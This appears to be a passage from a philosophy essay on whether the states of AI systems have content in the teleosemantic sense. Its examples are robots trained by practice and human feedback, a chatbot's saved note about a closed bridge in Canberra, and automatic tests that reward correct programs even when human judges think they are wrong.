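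Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax." It then had to follow an instruction to pick up a dax, and got a reward if it succeeded. The agent had no physical body, but a state that represented the wrong object as a dax would have led it to pick up the wrong thing and lose the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its states could refer to objects in the simulated world.

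### Robots that learn by acting

In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems are now vision-language-action models rather than systems like CLIP or SayCan. These models include Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) continued with *π0.7*. Developers train these models on images, language, the robot's readings of its own joints and records of its movements. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, some of the models' states persist because they help the robot act in ways that bring about the intended result.

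Wojciech Kryszak, the reader who compared models to oven controllers, suspected that they were starting to think a connection of this kind could change everything. But they never claimed that bodies were useless. On their view, a body matters if training depends on what the robot does with it, and whether training does can vary even within one project. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0, the general model behind Google's robots, could also control a robot by writing code, without any training on robot actions. When it does so, it is in a similar position to the language model in SayCan.

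Their description also fits some training methods better than others. Physical Intelligence writes that many of the impressive recent results in robot learning came only from training on human demonstrations. A robot trained this way succeeds during training when its movements match the demonstrator's, much as a language model succeeds when it predicts the next token. The cup affects the training only through its effect on how the demonstrator moved.

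The company's method, Recap, adds corrections from people and practice by the robot itself. *π\*0.6* (2025) reports that practice more than doubled the amount of work the robot got through on some of the hardest tasks and at least halved some failure rates. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Suppose one of its states locates a cup two centimetres to the left of its actual position. The gripper closes on nothing, the attempt fails, and training weakens whatever led to the mistake. On Papineau's version of teleosemantics, the state is about where the cup is, because closing the gripper at a given spot gets hold of a cup only if a cup is there. The control system is also a consumer whose success depends on the world, and Mann and Pain's defence of Millikan relies on consumers of this kind.

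Even so, spilled coffee doesn't adjust a robot's parameters by itself, whereas a frog that misses a fly goes hungry whether or not anyone records the miss. *π\*0.6* describes its method as using "human reward feedback and interventions", so people help determine which attempts count as successes. If someone glances at a pile of towels and doesn't notice that the bottom one is crumpled, training may reinforce crumpling. That person can at least see the towels, whereas a judge of text may have only a description. A camera could replace the person, but it could miss the crumpled towel too. *NORA-1.5* (2025) gets some of its rewards from a world model, a network that predicts what an action would lead to, so a predicted outcome can affect training even if it never happens.

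Outcomes may also train only part of a robot. In another method from Physical Intelligence, a small added program learns from minutes or hours of practice, while the large model isn't trained further. This made the most delicate stages of four tasks up to three times as fast. But the outcomes select among states of the small program, so they don't give new functions to states in the large model. We can't infer that a robot's "cup" state is about cups just because the robot gets better at picking them up.

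Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can verify that vision-language-action models perform physical reasoning. A system's state can be about a cup even if the system doesn't reason about physics, just as a frog's state can be about flies. But content is similarly hard to verify, because a successful grip doesn't show which state made it succeed. To find out, researchers would need to change the suspected state and see whether the gripper goes to the wrong place.

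### A note about a bridge

Many chatbots can search the web and save notes for later. Suppose a user asks one whether a bridge in Canberra is open. It searches, finds a report that the bridge is closed, and saves the note "bridge closed". The next day the user asks for a route across the city, and the chatbot reads the note and suggests a route that avoids the bridge. Something in this system seems to represent the bridge as closed, but the language model's parameters haven't changed, and its activity from the day before is gone.

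The note is a good candidate. The model wrote it one day and used it the next, much as one bee's dance guides another bee, and the route will be poor if the bridge has reopened. On Millikan's theory of words, the note can also be about the bridge regardless of what the model's states are about. But the note has effects only when the model reads it, and the activity this causes in the model may represent the bridge too. That depends on whether training preserved the model's way of reading because it helped the model use true information. If developers trained the model to search and rewarded answers that matched reliable sources, it arguably did. If they added the search tool after training, any such function must have come from the model's earlier training on other texts.

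Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should identify the states that bear the content and help us predict the effects of intervening on them. Here we could change the note to "bridge open". If the chatbot now plans a route over the bridge, the system was relying on the note and not on anything the model had stored about Canberra. We could also leave the note alone and edit the model's activity as it reads. If that changes the route as well, both the note and the activity carry the information at different stages, and we don't need to choose one as the real bearer.

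The whole system could acquire functions of its own if something selected among its notes. Suppose it kept notes that had led to successful routes and deleted those that had led drivers to closed roads. A note would then survive partly because it matched the roads, even though nobody had adjusted the model's parameters. Most of the history that mattered to the note's content would have taken place outside the language model, and without its notes the same model would have no state about the closure the note recorded.

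### Right when the selectors are wrong

Robots and automatic checks partly answer Cojocariu's charge that a model's content belongs to its raters. A robot that practises making espresso has encounters of its own, which he thinks a learner needs. People still set its standard of success, since the robot has no use for espresso, but they also set the standard for a detection dog, which has no use for explosives.

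An automatic check, unlike a human judge, can reward a model for being right when people are wrong. Suppose a model writes a program so odd that every programmer is sure it is wrong. Human judges would mark it down, but if it passes a thorough set of automatic tests, training will strengthen the states that produced it, including any that correctly tracked what the program would do. The content of such a state can't come from what the model's developers or the people who wrote the tests believed about the program, because they would have thought it was wrong.

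Running a program can show whether it works, but a sentence about the capital of Australia can't be tested this way, and neither can most of what people ask chatbots about. For capitals, illnesses and wars, somebody must already know the answer to judge whether the model is right. The case that a text-bound model has content about these things therefore still depends on whether it can get that content as a pupil does, from an atlas and a teacher who marks the answers.
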